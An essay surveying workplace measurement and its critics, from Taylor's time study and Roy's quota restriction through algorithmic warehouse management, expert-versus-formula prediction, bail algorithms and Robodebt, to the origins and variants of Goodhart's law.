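The rating is the observer's estimate of how hard the worker was trying, and the allowance covers rest and delays. Suppose the watch shows 2 minutes for one piece. If the observer thinks the worker was going at a normal pace, he rates him at 100%, adds a 15% allowance and gets 2.3 minutes, or 261 pieces in ten hours. If he thinks the worker was dawdling, he rates him at 80%, adds the same allowance and gets 1.84 minutes, or 326 pieces. The difference of 65 pieces comes entirely from the observer's opinion of the worker. The observer can't leave out the rating, because a worker who knows that the timing will set his quota has a good reason to go slowly.

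The old foreman's guess was also a judgement, and probably a worse one. Hoxie's finding matters because Taylor wanted measurement to replace bargaining. He said that a fair day's work would become a question for scientific investigation "instead of a subject to be bargained and haggled over". If opinion decides a fifth of the answer, workers have lost the right to bargain over a standard that still depends partly on somebody's opinion.

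### Planning and doing

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, thought the planning office mattered more than the stopwatch. He argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers first collect what workers know about the job, then move all the thinking into the office, and finally use their monopoly of that knowledge to control every step of the work. The work left on the shop floor takes less skill, so the employer can pay less for it and replace people more easily.

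Much of this comes from Taylor himself, who says the manager's new duties include gathering the workmen's traditional knowledge and reducing it to rules. He says he realised as a foreman that his men together had at least ten times his own knowledge and skill. He also reports their complaint that they were "not allowed to think or move" without interference.

Taylor answers this objection by comparing workers with surgeons. A young surgeon also works under close supervision, with standard instruments and methods, and this training frees him to add to what others have discovered instead of rediscovering it. Taylor also wanted managers to test workers' suggestions and pay cash for the good ones, and he says that labourers often moved up to machinists' jobs. The comparison is fair for a labourer who learns to run a lathe, but it does not fit Schmidt, who handled pig iron. A surgeon learns the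 reasons for the method and eventually decides for himself, whereas Taylor held that the ideal pig-iron handler was too stupid to understand the science of his own job, and told Schmidt there was to be no back talk.

Braverman's larger claim, that industry as a whole removes skill from work, is more doubtful. Somebody has to do the planning, maintain the machines and write the instructions, and those jobs can take more skill than the ones they replace. He also says little about how workers respond, though they may withhold what they know.

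### Why workers hold back

Taylor thought deliberate slow working was the greatest evil in industry, and he explained it better than most of his critics did. Suppose a firm pays 10 cents a piece and its men usually make 20 pieces a day, for $2. One of them works harder, makes 30 and earns $3. His employer, who thinks $2 is enough for a man of that class, cuts the price to 6⅔ cents. He and everyone else on the job must now make 30 pieces for the pay they used to get for 20. This is the ratchet effect, in which employers raise a quota once a worker beats it.

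When friends among the workmen asked Taylor whether they should produce more, he told them that in their place he would fight against doing so, just as they were.

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the ratchet formally in 1980. In a simple version, the firm pays a bonus *b* for each piece above the quota and resets the quota every week:

new quota = old quota + λ × (output − old quota)

Here λ is how far the quota moves towards last week's output. If the worker values a dollar next week at *d* times a dollar today, one extra piece this week is worth

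b × (1 − d) / (1 − d + dλ)

to him, after subtracting the bonuses he will lose to higher quotas later. If the quota moves halfway each week and *d* is 0.99, the extra piece is worth about 2% of its bonus. With no ratchet λ is zero, and he keeps it all.

A worker who may soon leave has less to lose. With a one-in-ten chance of leaving each week, *d* falls to about 0.89 and the extra piece is worth about 20% of its bonus to him. But the workers who stay must meet the quota he leaves behind, so older workers put pressure on newcomers. Taylor heard a twelve-year-old golf caddy explain to a keen new boy that they were paid by the hour, and that the others would beat him if he walked too fast.

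The sociologist Donald Roy recorded how this worked in practice during about eleven months as a drill operator in a machine shop, starting in 1944. In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), he reports that piece workers were guaranteed 85 cents an hour and that his workmates warned him never to turn in more than about $1.25, even on jobs where he could earn more. If he did, they said, the time-study men would come back and cut the piece rate. On easy jobs, the operators reached $1.25 and stopped. When a job paid too little per piece for them to get near $1.25, they slowed right down and took the guaranteed 85 cents. Roy's own hourly earnings clustered at these two levels.

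The managers therefore could learn little from their production records about how much the shop could produce. Michael Burawoy, another sociologist, happened to take a job in the same plant thirty years later and found that the operators still had a customary ceiling on output.

Taylor's remedy was to set the task by measurement and promise that the higher pay would be permanent. This would work if workers believed the promise, but the standard lasts only until somebody finds a quicker method. A manager who wants to cut the rate can therefore change a tool and time the job again.

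### Who gets the gains

Taylor thought higher output could benefit both workers and employers. He claimed that at least 50,000 Americans already worked under his system, earning 30% to 100% more than similar men nearby, and that output had doubled on average. American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor* lists leading reformers among his admirers, including Brandeis and the magazine editor Herbert Croly, who hoped to make labour richer without making capital poorer.

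Some people thought Schmidt should have had more than a 61% raise for nearly four times the output. Taylor replied that the work tired Schmidt no more than an ordinary day's labour, that the improvement was somebody else's idea, and that it would be unfair to pay him several times as much as equally hard-working labourers. He added that consumers would eventually get most of the gain through cheaper iron. These are respectable reasons for not giving Schmidt the whole gain, but they don't explain why the managers should decide how to divide it.

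Taylor's own figures are weak evidence that these methods work, but there is now much better evidence. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013) reports a randomised trial in large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month assessing every plant, then four more months helping managers in the treated plants adopt practices from a list of 38, such as recording defects, logging machine breakdowns, tracking stock and paying for performance. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the others. When the researchers returned some years later, about half of the adopted practices had lapsed, but the treated plants were still ahead.

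That 17% figure is evidence that measurement in factories isn't mostly for show. But much of what the Indian managers began to measure was cloth, yarn and machines, and a loom doesn't slow down because someone is recording its breakdowns. The trial therefore strongly supports Taylor's work on shovels, but gives much less support to his timing of workers like Schmidt. It also wasn't designed to find out whether weavers ended up better off.

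### When software holds the stopwatch

Modern warehouse workers carry scanners that record every item they handle, so nobody has to time them with a watch. In a letter *The Verge* published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. The company said supervisors could override the system.

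Bethlehem's labourers also had a quota, daily feedback and office staff who planned their work, and they could lose their place if they kept missing the task. But Taylor's clerks reported once a day, and a person decided what to do about a run of yellow slips. The French data protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse business in December 2023, objecting to measures that flagged a worker for scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, and others that recorded interruptions as short as a minute. Amazon disputed the decision.

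The software can also treat rest more crudely than Taylor did. His rule for pig iron required the handler to be free of any load for 57% of the day, and someone told Schmidt to sit down. A program that measures only the gaps between scans will count the same rest as lost time.

Software also makes it harder for workers to hold back output together. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest 5% of its 1,000 pickers each week. One picker's output barely affects the threshold, so she can make a warning less likely by speeding up. If they all go 10% faster, the warehouse still warns 50 people. Roy's workmates could enforce a ceiling because they knew one another and could see who was breaking it. That is much harder among a thousand people, many of whom will leave within the year. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas and considers a worker's experience, safety and the performance of her peers.

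The most serious question is whether the pace injures people, and the evidence is contested. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, under Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. They calculated that Amazon's warehouse workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as other warehouse workers in each of the previous seven years. They also described two internal Amazon studies: Project Soteria, which found a link between speed and injuries, and Project Elderwand, which estimated how many times a picker could repeat the same movements in a shift before the risk to her back increased. According to the staff, Amazon rejected changes suggested by the studies because it was worried about productivity.

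Amazon replied that the report was factually wrong and relied on selective, outdated information. It said that a second team had reviewed Soteria and found the analysis invalid, and that the company's recordable injury rate in the United States had fallen by 28% since 2019.

The comparison with other warehouses is suggestive, but Amazon's warehouses differ from the others in more than pace, and firms may not record injuries equally well. Soteria would be better evidence because it looked at speed within a single company, but without its data an outsider cannot tell which of Amazon's teams was right. A fall of 28% is also compatible with a pace that still injures people, because better equipment and training could have lowered the rate from a high starting point.

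Such systems have spread beyond warehouses. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD study, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff. About 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% on average in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include a program that only records working hours. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and a similar share said they could not easily follow the software's logic.

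On ride-hailing platforms, software also sets the price of the work. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain who had obtained their own records. After Uber began to vary pay from trip to trip in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and drivers' average hourly earnings, before costs and after inflation, fell from more than £22 to just over £19. Uber disputed the findings, and drivers who volunteer their records may not be typical. Whatever the exact figures, a pay cut is harder to detect than it was in Roy's machine shop, where workers knew the price of every job and would have noticed a cut the same day. When each trip has its own price, a driver can't tell a rate cut from a bad week unless she compares months of records with other drivers.

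## Formulas against judgement: what numbers leave out

Taylor's planning office could work only if managers could write down what their workers knew. Many critics of government by numbers doubt that anyone can write down the knowledge that matters most. A figure is useful to a distant office only if people there can understand it without having been present. Whoever compiles it must therefore leave out anything that only people on site would understand, and the office then decides without that information.

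A boy who missed twelve days of school may have had measles, played truant or stayed at home to look after his mother. His teacher knows which and would treat the three cases differently, but the ministry's form has only one box for absences. If the ministry let every teacher add a paragraph, it could no longer total the absences.

The economist Friedrich Hayek used a similar argument against central planning in 1945. He wrote that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and never reaches a planner as statistics. But he wanted to rely on prices instead, and a price is also a number without its context. When tin becomes more expensive, a manufacturer uses less of it without needing to know which mine has closed.

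A measurement can even work because it leaves things out. Ohnesorge (2024), in *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, describes the Rossi-Forel scale, which sorted earthquakes into ten levels by signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Residents cared about many of these signs and could check them themselves. But the signs did not rise and fall together, and nobody could show that the levels were evenly spaced. Seismologists got a precise scale of earthquake size only by setting aside what residents cared about. Critics therefore have to show that an omission makes decisions worse, not just that a number omits something.

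### Why officials tie their own hands

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials accept numbers, despite how much they omit, mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement. A respected engineer can simply say that a bridge is worth building, but one whose motives people suspect does better to show that he followed a rule that left him no choice.

Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood control only where the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies kept attacking the Corps's projects, and it answered with increasingly detailed rules for counting benefits. French state engineers in the nineteenth century also calculated a great deal, but as a secure elite they kept more freedom to depart from the result. British actuaries,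 who had a profession to protect, told a parliamentary committee in the 1850s that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary's opinion on whether an insurer was sound.

If Porter is right that officials adopt formulas for protection, the spread of formulas is poor evidence that they are either better or worse than judgement. An engineer who is free to use judgement can build a dam to please a senator, so people had reason to distrust the Corps. Ohnesorge notes that histories like Porter's imply a case for rejecting quantification altogether but rarely endorse it.

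### The forest and the timber tables

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much wood, and therefore revenue, a forest would yield each year. Foresters sorted the trees into size classes, worked out the timber in a standard tree of each class, and multiplied by the number of trees in that class. Their tables left out the fodder, fruit, bark and medicinal plants that peasants took from the forest.

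The foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared mixed woodland and planted spruce trees of the same age in straight rows, which were easy to count and fell. Spruce takes around eighty years to mature. The first generation grew very well, but the second did much worse. Scott argues that the first trees had lived off soil built up by the old forest, which spruce alone did not replenish, and that pests and storms did more damage among identical trees. Foresters later put out nest boxes and ant colonies to replace what their predecessors had cleared away.

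For most of a century, anyone who compared the foresters' tables with the timber would have concluded that the method worked. The long delay before the problem appeared is the most worrying part of the story. The story is less convincing as an argument against measurement, because counting the trees did no harm until foresters replanted the forest, and their successors discovered the problem partly by measuring yields. Scott thought that simplified records led to disaster only in combination with other conditions, such as an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it.

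### Checking the paperwork

An office that cannot observe the work can send an auditor, but the auditor can't observe most of it either. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors therefore tend to check an organisation's own controls. They ask whether a university has a procedure for reviewing its courses and whether somebody signed the form. The university learns to keep good records, which show an outsider that a review took place but not whether the teaching is good.

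Power later wrote about measures built from other measures, such as rankings that combine several ratings. Mennicken and Espeland observe that people often use these far from the settings where they were produced, and that they still look precise, though they may not be.

Power's book offers a diagnosis with examples but doesn't establish how often audits miss bad work. Checking controls can also be sensible, because nobody can watch forty nurses at once, and a ward with no record of who gave which drug has a problem however good its nurses are.

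### Experts against equations

Porter, Scott and Power say little about the quality of the judgement that numbers replaced. Psychologists had been testing this for decades. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, collected about twenty studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In each, experts and a formula predicted the same thing about the same people, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and researchers compared the predictions with what happened. The formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one. In one study, counsellors predicting students' grades did no better than a formula that used only school rank and a test score, even though the counsellors had both of these and an interview.

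Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, formulas were about a tenth more accurate. The two methods often tied, and experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. The average advantage was not huge, but using a formula also costs much less than employing a psychologist.

Inconsistency explains part of the gap between experts and formulas. Suppose a formula's scores correlate at 0.5 with the outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An expert weighs the evidence exactly as the formula does, except that her ratings also vary with her mood, so they correlate at only 0.8 with the formula's scores. Her ratings then correlate with the outcome at 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Anything extra she knows about the case has to make up this loss before she can predict better than the formula.

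Judges can decide similar cases very differently. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag reported in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Mullainathan, an economist, describes wide variation in how American criminal courts treat similar defendants, both between judges and from day to day with the same judge. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* uses half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges to suggest another test, which is whether a ruling can be predicted before the judge hears the case. The paper treats predictability as a sign of indifference, because the judge may be giving little weight to the facts, though some cases may simply be obvious from the file.

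Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and he has just broken his leg, the formula is wrong. But experts see such exceptions more often than they occur. An A&E nurse who ignores the four-hour target on a hunch may well have found a real exception, but her hospital can't tell whether such hunches help overall unless it records them and compares them with what happened.

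### The bail study

Bail is a harder test of formulas, because the judge sees the defendant and a program has only the file. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied hundreds of thousands of New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this from age, the current charge and the criminal record, then tested it on cases not used in training.

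The data included outcomes only for people whom judges had released. A man in jail cannot miss his court date, so nobody knows whether he would have. Judges may have jailed some people because of how they behaved in the courtroom. If so, the program would underestimate the risk of releasing them.

The researchers got round part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since chance largely determined which judge heard a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and 18 of them fail to appear. A strict judge with similar cases releases 80, and 14 fail to appear. The program ranks the lenient judge's 90 by predicted risk and selects the top ten for jail. Because the lenient judge released all 90, the researchers can see how many of those ten failed to appear. If seven did, jailing the ten would have left 80 people released and 11 failures, three fewer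 than the strict judge had.

This method can test only which defendants to jail in addition to those whom lenient judges already jail. For the full simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, using released defendants with similar records. By those estimates, the program could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The second figure is less certain because it depends on releasing many people whom judges jailed. But some of the judges' mistakes can be observed without estimates. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the program ranked as the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

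A judge may also have wanted something other than attendance, such as keeping a father in his job. The researchers found that the program could reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. This answers some versions of the objection, but their data could not cover everything a judge might care about.

The simulation also assumes that judges act on the predictions. Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score since 2011, and Megan Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Releases rose only slightly, so jailing fell by far less than the simulation's 41.9%. Judges gradually returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and new offences went up a little.

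Critics of risk scores often cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid, in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a repeat of the experiment with nearly the same result. But the participants were told after each answer whether they were right, and judges seldom get such feedback. Without it, the algorithms did clearly better than people. They also did better when both had more information about each defendant, which is a problem for the information argument, since it implies that extra detail should help the humans.

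### When the formula should win

In the studies that favour formulas, people agree on the outcome they want to predict, somebody records it, and the link between evidence and outcome stays much the same from old cases to new ones. Student grades meet all three conditions. Bail decisions come fairly close, although courts can record whether defendants appear in court only for those they release.

Testing a formula against expert judgement requires an agreed outcome, a reliable record of that outcome, and conditions that stay stable. Most of the critics' cases lack at least one of these. Prussian officials recorded timber carefully, but the peasants never agreed that timber was the purpose of a forest, and replanting changed the soil conditions that the officials' tables assumed. People who fight over a dam disagree about what counts as a benefit, so no later result could settle whether the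 Army Corps of Engineers' formula or an engineer's opinion was better. Universities collect many forms about teaching but have no agreed record of its quality.

Meehl and Scott can therefore both be right. But experts are not automatically better where formulas fail. Unless someone records the outcomes, nobody can show that an expert's judgement is any good, and she never finds out about her own mistakes. The remaining reasons to rely on her, that she can listen, explain herself and take responsibility, are good ones but have little to do with accuracy.

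### Predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues apply the objection to modern software. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that predict an individual's future and help decide what to do with that person, using machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data. An example is a college that uses such a system to admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades. The term does not cover a college that admits everyone above a fixed test score, or one whose software copies admissions officers' past choices.

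Officials like basing decisions on predictions because it seems to spare them an argument about policy. Once they choose an outcome, the best rule is whichever predicts it most accurately. In one thought experiment, a state drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of accidents. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers lose out, some families move house to improve their scores, and nobody can tell in advance when a child will be allowed to drive.

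The critics' most important objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A program may correctly predict that a student will leave college, but extra tutoring will not keep her if she is leaving to move to another city. Another program correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. They did better because doctors were sending them to intensive care. Using the score to give them less care would have removed the reason for their good results.

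Accuracy can also fall when software moves to a new place. Epic, an American health technology company, claimed that its sepsis detection tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy. The measure is the chance that the tool rates a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, independent researchers measured its score at 0.63.

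Wang and colleagues apply seven such objections to eight systems and find at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. The other objections include poor proxies, such as healthcare costs in place of illness, and the difficulty of appealing against a decision nobody can explain. They conclude that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, so that campaigners no longer have to prove harm each time. They called such systems presumptively illegitimate in an early draft, and argue in the abstract of the 2024 journal version that the systems "fail on [their] own terms".

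The 56 combinations of eight systems and seven objections are weaker evidence than they seem. The systems were chosen partly because they were so consequential, and for the life insurance program the evidence is partial or circumstantial on all seven objections. The paper attributes this partly to developers' secrecy, which is fair. Several objections also apply to people. A judge who sets bail knows about arrests rather than crimes, and cannot foresee an offence committed on the spur of the moment either. In practice, a presumption against software favours whatever it would replace, which may be the judge in Miami who grants 5% of claims. The paper does allow that a system might be legitimate if every alternative had serious faults.

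Defenders also argue that some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and others had earlier given the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because carrying one does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem that simple. In bail decisions, for example, it also matters whether a defendant who is likely to miss court might come if he had help getting there.

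They do not object to formulas as such, and note that simple scores worked out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning. Where nobody can predict success, they suggest lotteries among qualified applicants. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a large group that includes all four, want researchers to treat automated systems as policy interventions and study the decisions and outcomes that follow. This seems a better test than accuracy, and researchers could apply it to human decision makers too.

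### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme involved no machine learning and predicted nothing. It used one line of arithmetic. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied the welfare department with annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the department used them from 2015:

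1. Take the person's employment income for the whole tax year.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of that year.
3. Compare the result with what the person reported while on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to do so, demand repayment.

Suppose a benefit, simpler than the real ones, pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar over $100 earned in that fortnight. Kim earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income and receives $6,500. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if she hid $1,000 each time she claimed. On that income she should have received only $50 a fortnight. The scheme therefore claims back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850, and could add a 10% penalty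 of $585, although she owes nothing.

Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed for the same 13 fortnights as Kim and hid his earnings would owe the full $5,850. His annual income would also be $26,000. Nobody can tell him from Kim using the annual figure, because it doesn't show when she worked.

Real cases were much like this. According to The Conversation, Deanna Amato worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Her test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, told ANU Reporter that when he spotted the likely error in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

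The department had long compared its records with tax data, but before Robodebt it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. According to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and used their legal powers to get information from employers. Robodebt left the recipient to disprove the figure, sometimes with evidence from 2010-11.

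According to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, often produced wrong results and caused suffering to recipients and their families. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Albanese quoted the day it reported, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that the 2015 proposal to ministers did not mention averaging, or another department's advice that using it in this way was unlawful.

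Defenders of formulas can fairly say that this was a bad formula. Whether Kim owes money depends on the law and payslips, and the correct rule is itself arithmetic, which requires fortnightly figures rather than expert intuition. But officers used to collect those figures. The department treated their work as an expense of running the calculation, although the calculation wasn't safe without it.

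For years, outside checks did not stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal in 2015. It lacked enough admissible evidence to refer either official to prosecutors, and it cleared four other people. The Ombudsman depended on documents and explanations from the departments he was checking, a position Power would have recognised.

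The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that where government automates decisions, there should be a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also recommended that the welfare agency's senior executives spend time serving the public on the front line.

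## Goodhart's law: why a measure fails when it becomes a target

Goodhart's law concerns numbers that were a good guide until somebody tried to use them for control. Robodebt's averages, by contrast, were a bad guide to fortnightly income from the day the department adopted them. An economist at the Bank of England, an American psychologist and an American economist each proposed a version of the law in 1975 or 1976. People often treat the three versions as one, but they differ on what fails and why.

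### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was talking about monetary policy. Central banks could not control inflation directly, so they looked for a monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus bank deposits) that had moved in step with national income, and tried to control that instead. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of the episode as reposted on a blog, Goodhart says he meant the remark as a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

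The psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator, such as crime figures or test scores, for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence covers only the first of these effects. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching. If a school teaches to the test, its scores become misleading and its pupils get a worse education. Versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, so he has a fair claim to have made the point before Goodhart.

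The economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to predict the effects of a new policy. People plan around the policy they live under, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. For years everyone expects 2% inflation. A statistician notices that unemployment was only 4% in the years when inflation reached 4%, and advises the government to keep inflation at 4% permanently. Workers and firms soon expect 4% and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5%.

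Nobody in this example cheats or has to meet a target. Lucas also offered economists a solution, which was to model how people decide instead of relying on past correlations. For that reason, Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than Lucas's argument. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument but is a little more general, because it also covers the authorities. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may ignore a bank they see manipulating the result.

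### Britain's money targets

In 1971 the British authorities removed their limits on bank lending. Banks competed hard for deposits, and broad money soon grew much faster than past statistical relationships implied. According to Goodhart, such relationships had broken down in many countries by 1975, generally most severely for whichever aggregate the central bank had chosen as its target. He repeats a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

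The dates don't fit this account very well. West Germany first published a target in late 1974 and Britain in 1976, so published targets had little time to do damage before Goodhart spoke. He acknowledges that the oil shock, high inflation and a property boom and bust had also disrupted the figures.

Britain's later experience is a better example. From 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government based its plan against inflation on limiting the growth of sterling M3, a broad total of cash and bank deposits, to 7–11% in the first year. It grew far faster, partly because a penalty on banks ended in June 1980. The Bank of England had long penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits rose too quickly. Banks had avoided the penalty by guaranteeing companies' IOUs, which investors held instead of deposits and which did not count towards the total. When the penalty ended, much of this business returned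 to the banks' books and the total jumped. Inflation nevertheless fell sharply over the next few years, and by 1987 the government had dropped the target.

Luck could also explain part of what Goodhart saw. Each country tended to target the monetary aggregate with the most stable record up to that date. If several aggregates are about equally reliable, the one with the best record has probably had some luck, and it will be less stable afterwards even if nobody reacts to the target. But it would then only become about as stable as the others. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a study by Andersen which found that in each country the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the rest. The paper takes this as a sign that people had responded to the targeting.

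### How the popular wording arose

The version most people know came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In a 1997 work on audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern credited the idea to Hoskin and phrased it more memorably: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

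Goodhart wrote about a relationship between two quantities and qualified his claim with "tend to", whereas Hoskin wrote about "every" measure. Strathern's example, which *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes, is narrower than her slogan. She wrote that the more people come to expect a certain examination result, the less the result distinguishes one student from another. If a fifth of students used to get an upper second and four-fifths do now, we learn less about any one of them from the grade. The increase could have happened because examiners became lenient or because students learned more, and in the second case the grade has become less informative because the target worked.

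The disappearance of a correlation does not prove that a target has failed. A good thermostat makes the boiler burn more gas on cold days, which keeps the room at 20 degrees. Anyone who plots gas use against room temperature will find no relationship, although the boiler is the only thing keeping the room warm.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a proxy can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

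The regressional kind can occur even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a firm gives applicants a test and hires whoever scores highest. That person is probably good at the job, but was probably also lucky on the day, so she will tend to be worse at the job than her score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the extremal kind, a relationship that held over the range people had observed fails outside it. An engineer who has measured wind only near the ground finds that it gets stronger with height. If he then looks for the windiest place by going as high as possible, he will leave the layer of air that the ground affects, and the rule will no longer apply. Sometimes, as here, conditions are different at the extremes. In other cases the true relationship was always slightly curved, but a straight line fit the original data well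 enough.

Causal failures happen when someone tries to reach a goal by changing a measure that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. In Steele's example, a government notices that births rise about a year after wedding ring sales do. To reduce births, it restricts ring sales. The policy fails because couples marry without rings or have children without marrying.

Adversarial failures involve other people with aims of their own, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider one form the closest match to Campbell's law. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) describes hospitals that hold patients in ambulances before the official wait begins. The patients wait just as long, but the figures don't include their time in the ambulance.

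One number can have several of these problems at once. The department at the top of an A&E table may have been lucky enough to have a mild winter, and it may also have ambulances queueing outside. Inspection can stop the queueing, but the department's ranking will still depend partly on luck.

### The best of a thousand candidates

The hiring example can be worked out exactly. Suppose each applicant has a true value V, and the test adds an error E to it, so that the score is

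U = V + E

V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of their sum, the score U. The expected value of V for a given score is therefore U/2.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer among 1,000 applicants therefore scores about 4.6 on average, but her expected true value is about 2.3.

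| Applicants | Average top score | Expected true value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

As the firm tests more people, the top score overstates the hire's true value by more, but that true value also keeps rising. An applicant chosen at random would be worth 0 on average, and a perfect test would find someone worth 3.2 among the thousand, so this rather poor test delivers about 70% of the possible gain. The overstatement hurts the firm only if it takes the score literally, for example by turning down someone it knows to be worth 3 in favour of the stranger who scored 4.6.

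The correlation between score and true value, by contrast, falls as selection gets stricter. It is 0.71 among all applicants, 0.38 among the top tenth by score, and 0.30 among the top hundredth. A manager who looked only at the people the firm had hired might conclude that the test was nearly worthless, even though the firm had used it to find them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for this pattern, in which the correlation approaches zero but the true value of those selected keeps rising.

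### When errors have heavy tails

All of this assumes that errors follow a bell curve, under which very large errors practically never happen. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, they are rare but do occur. For example, under one power law, errors above any given size are eight times as common as errors above twice that size.

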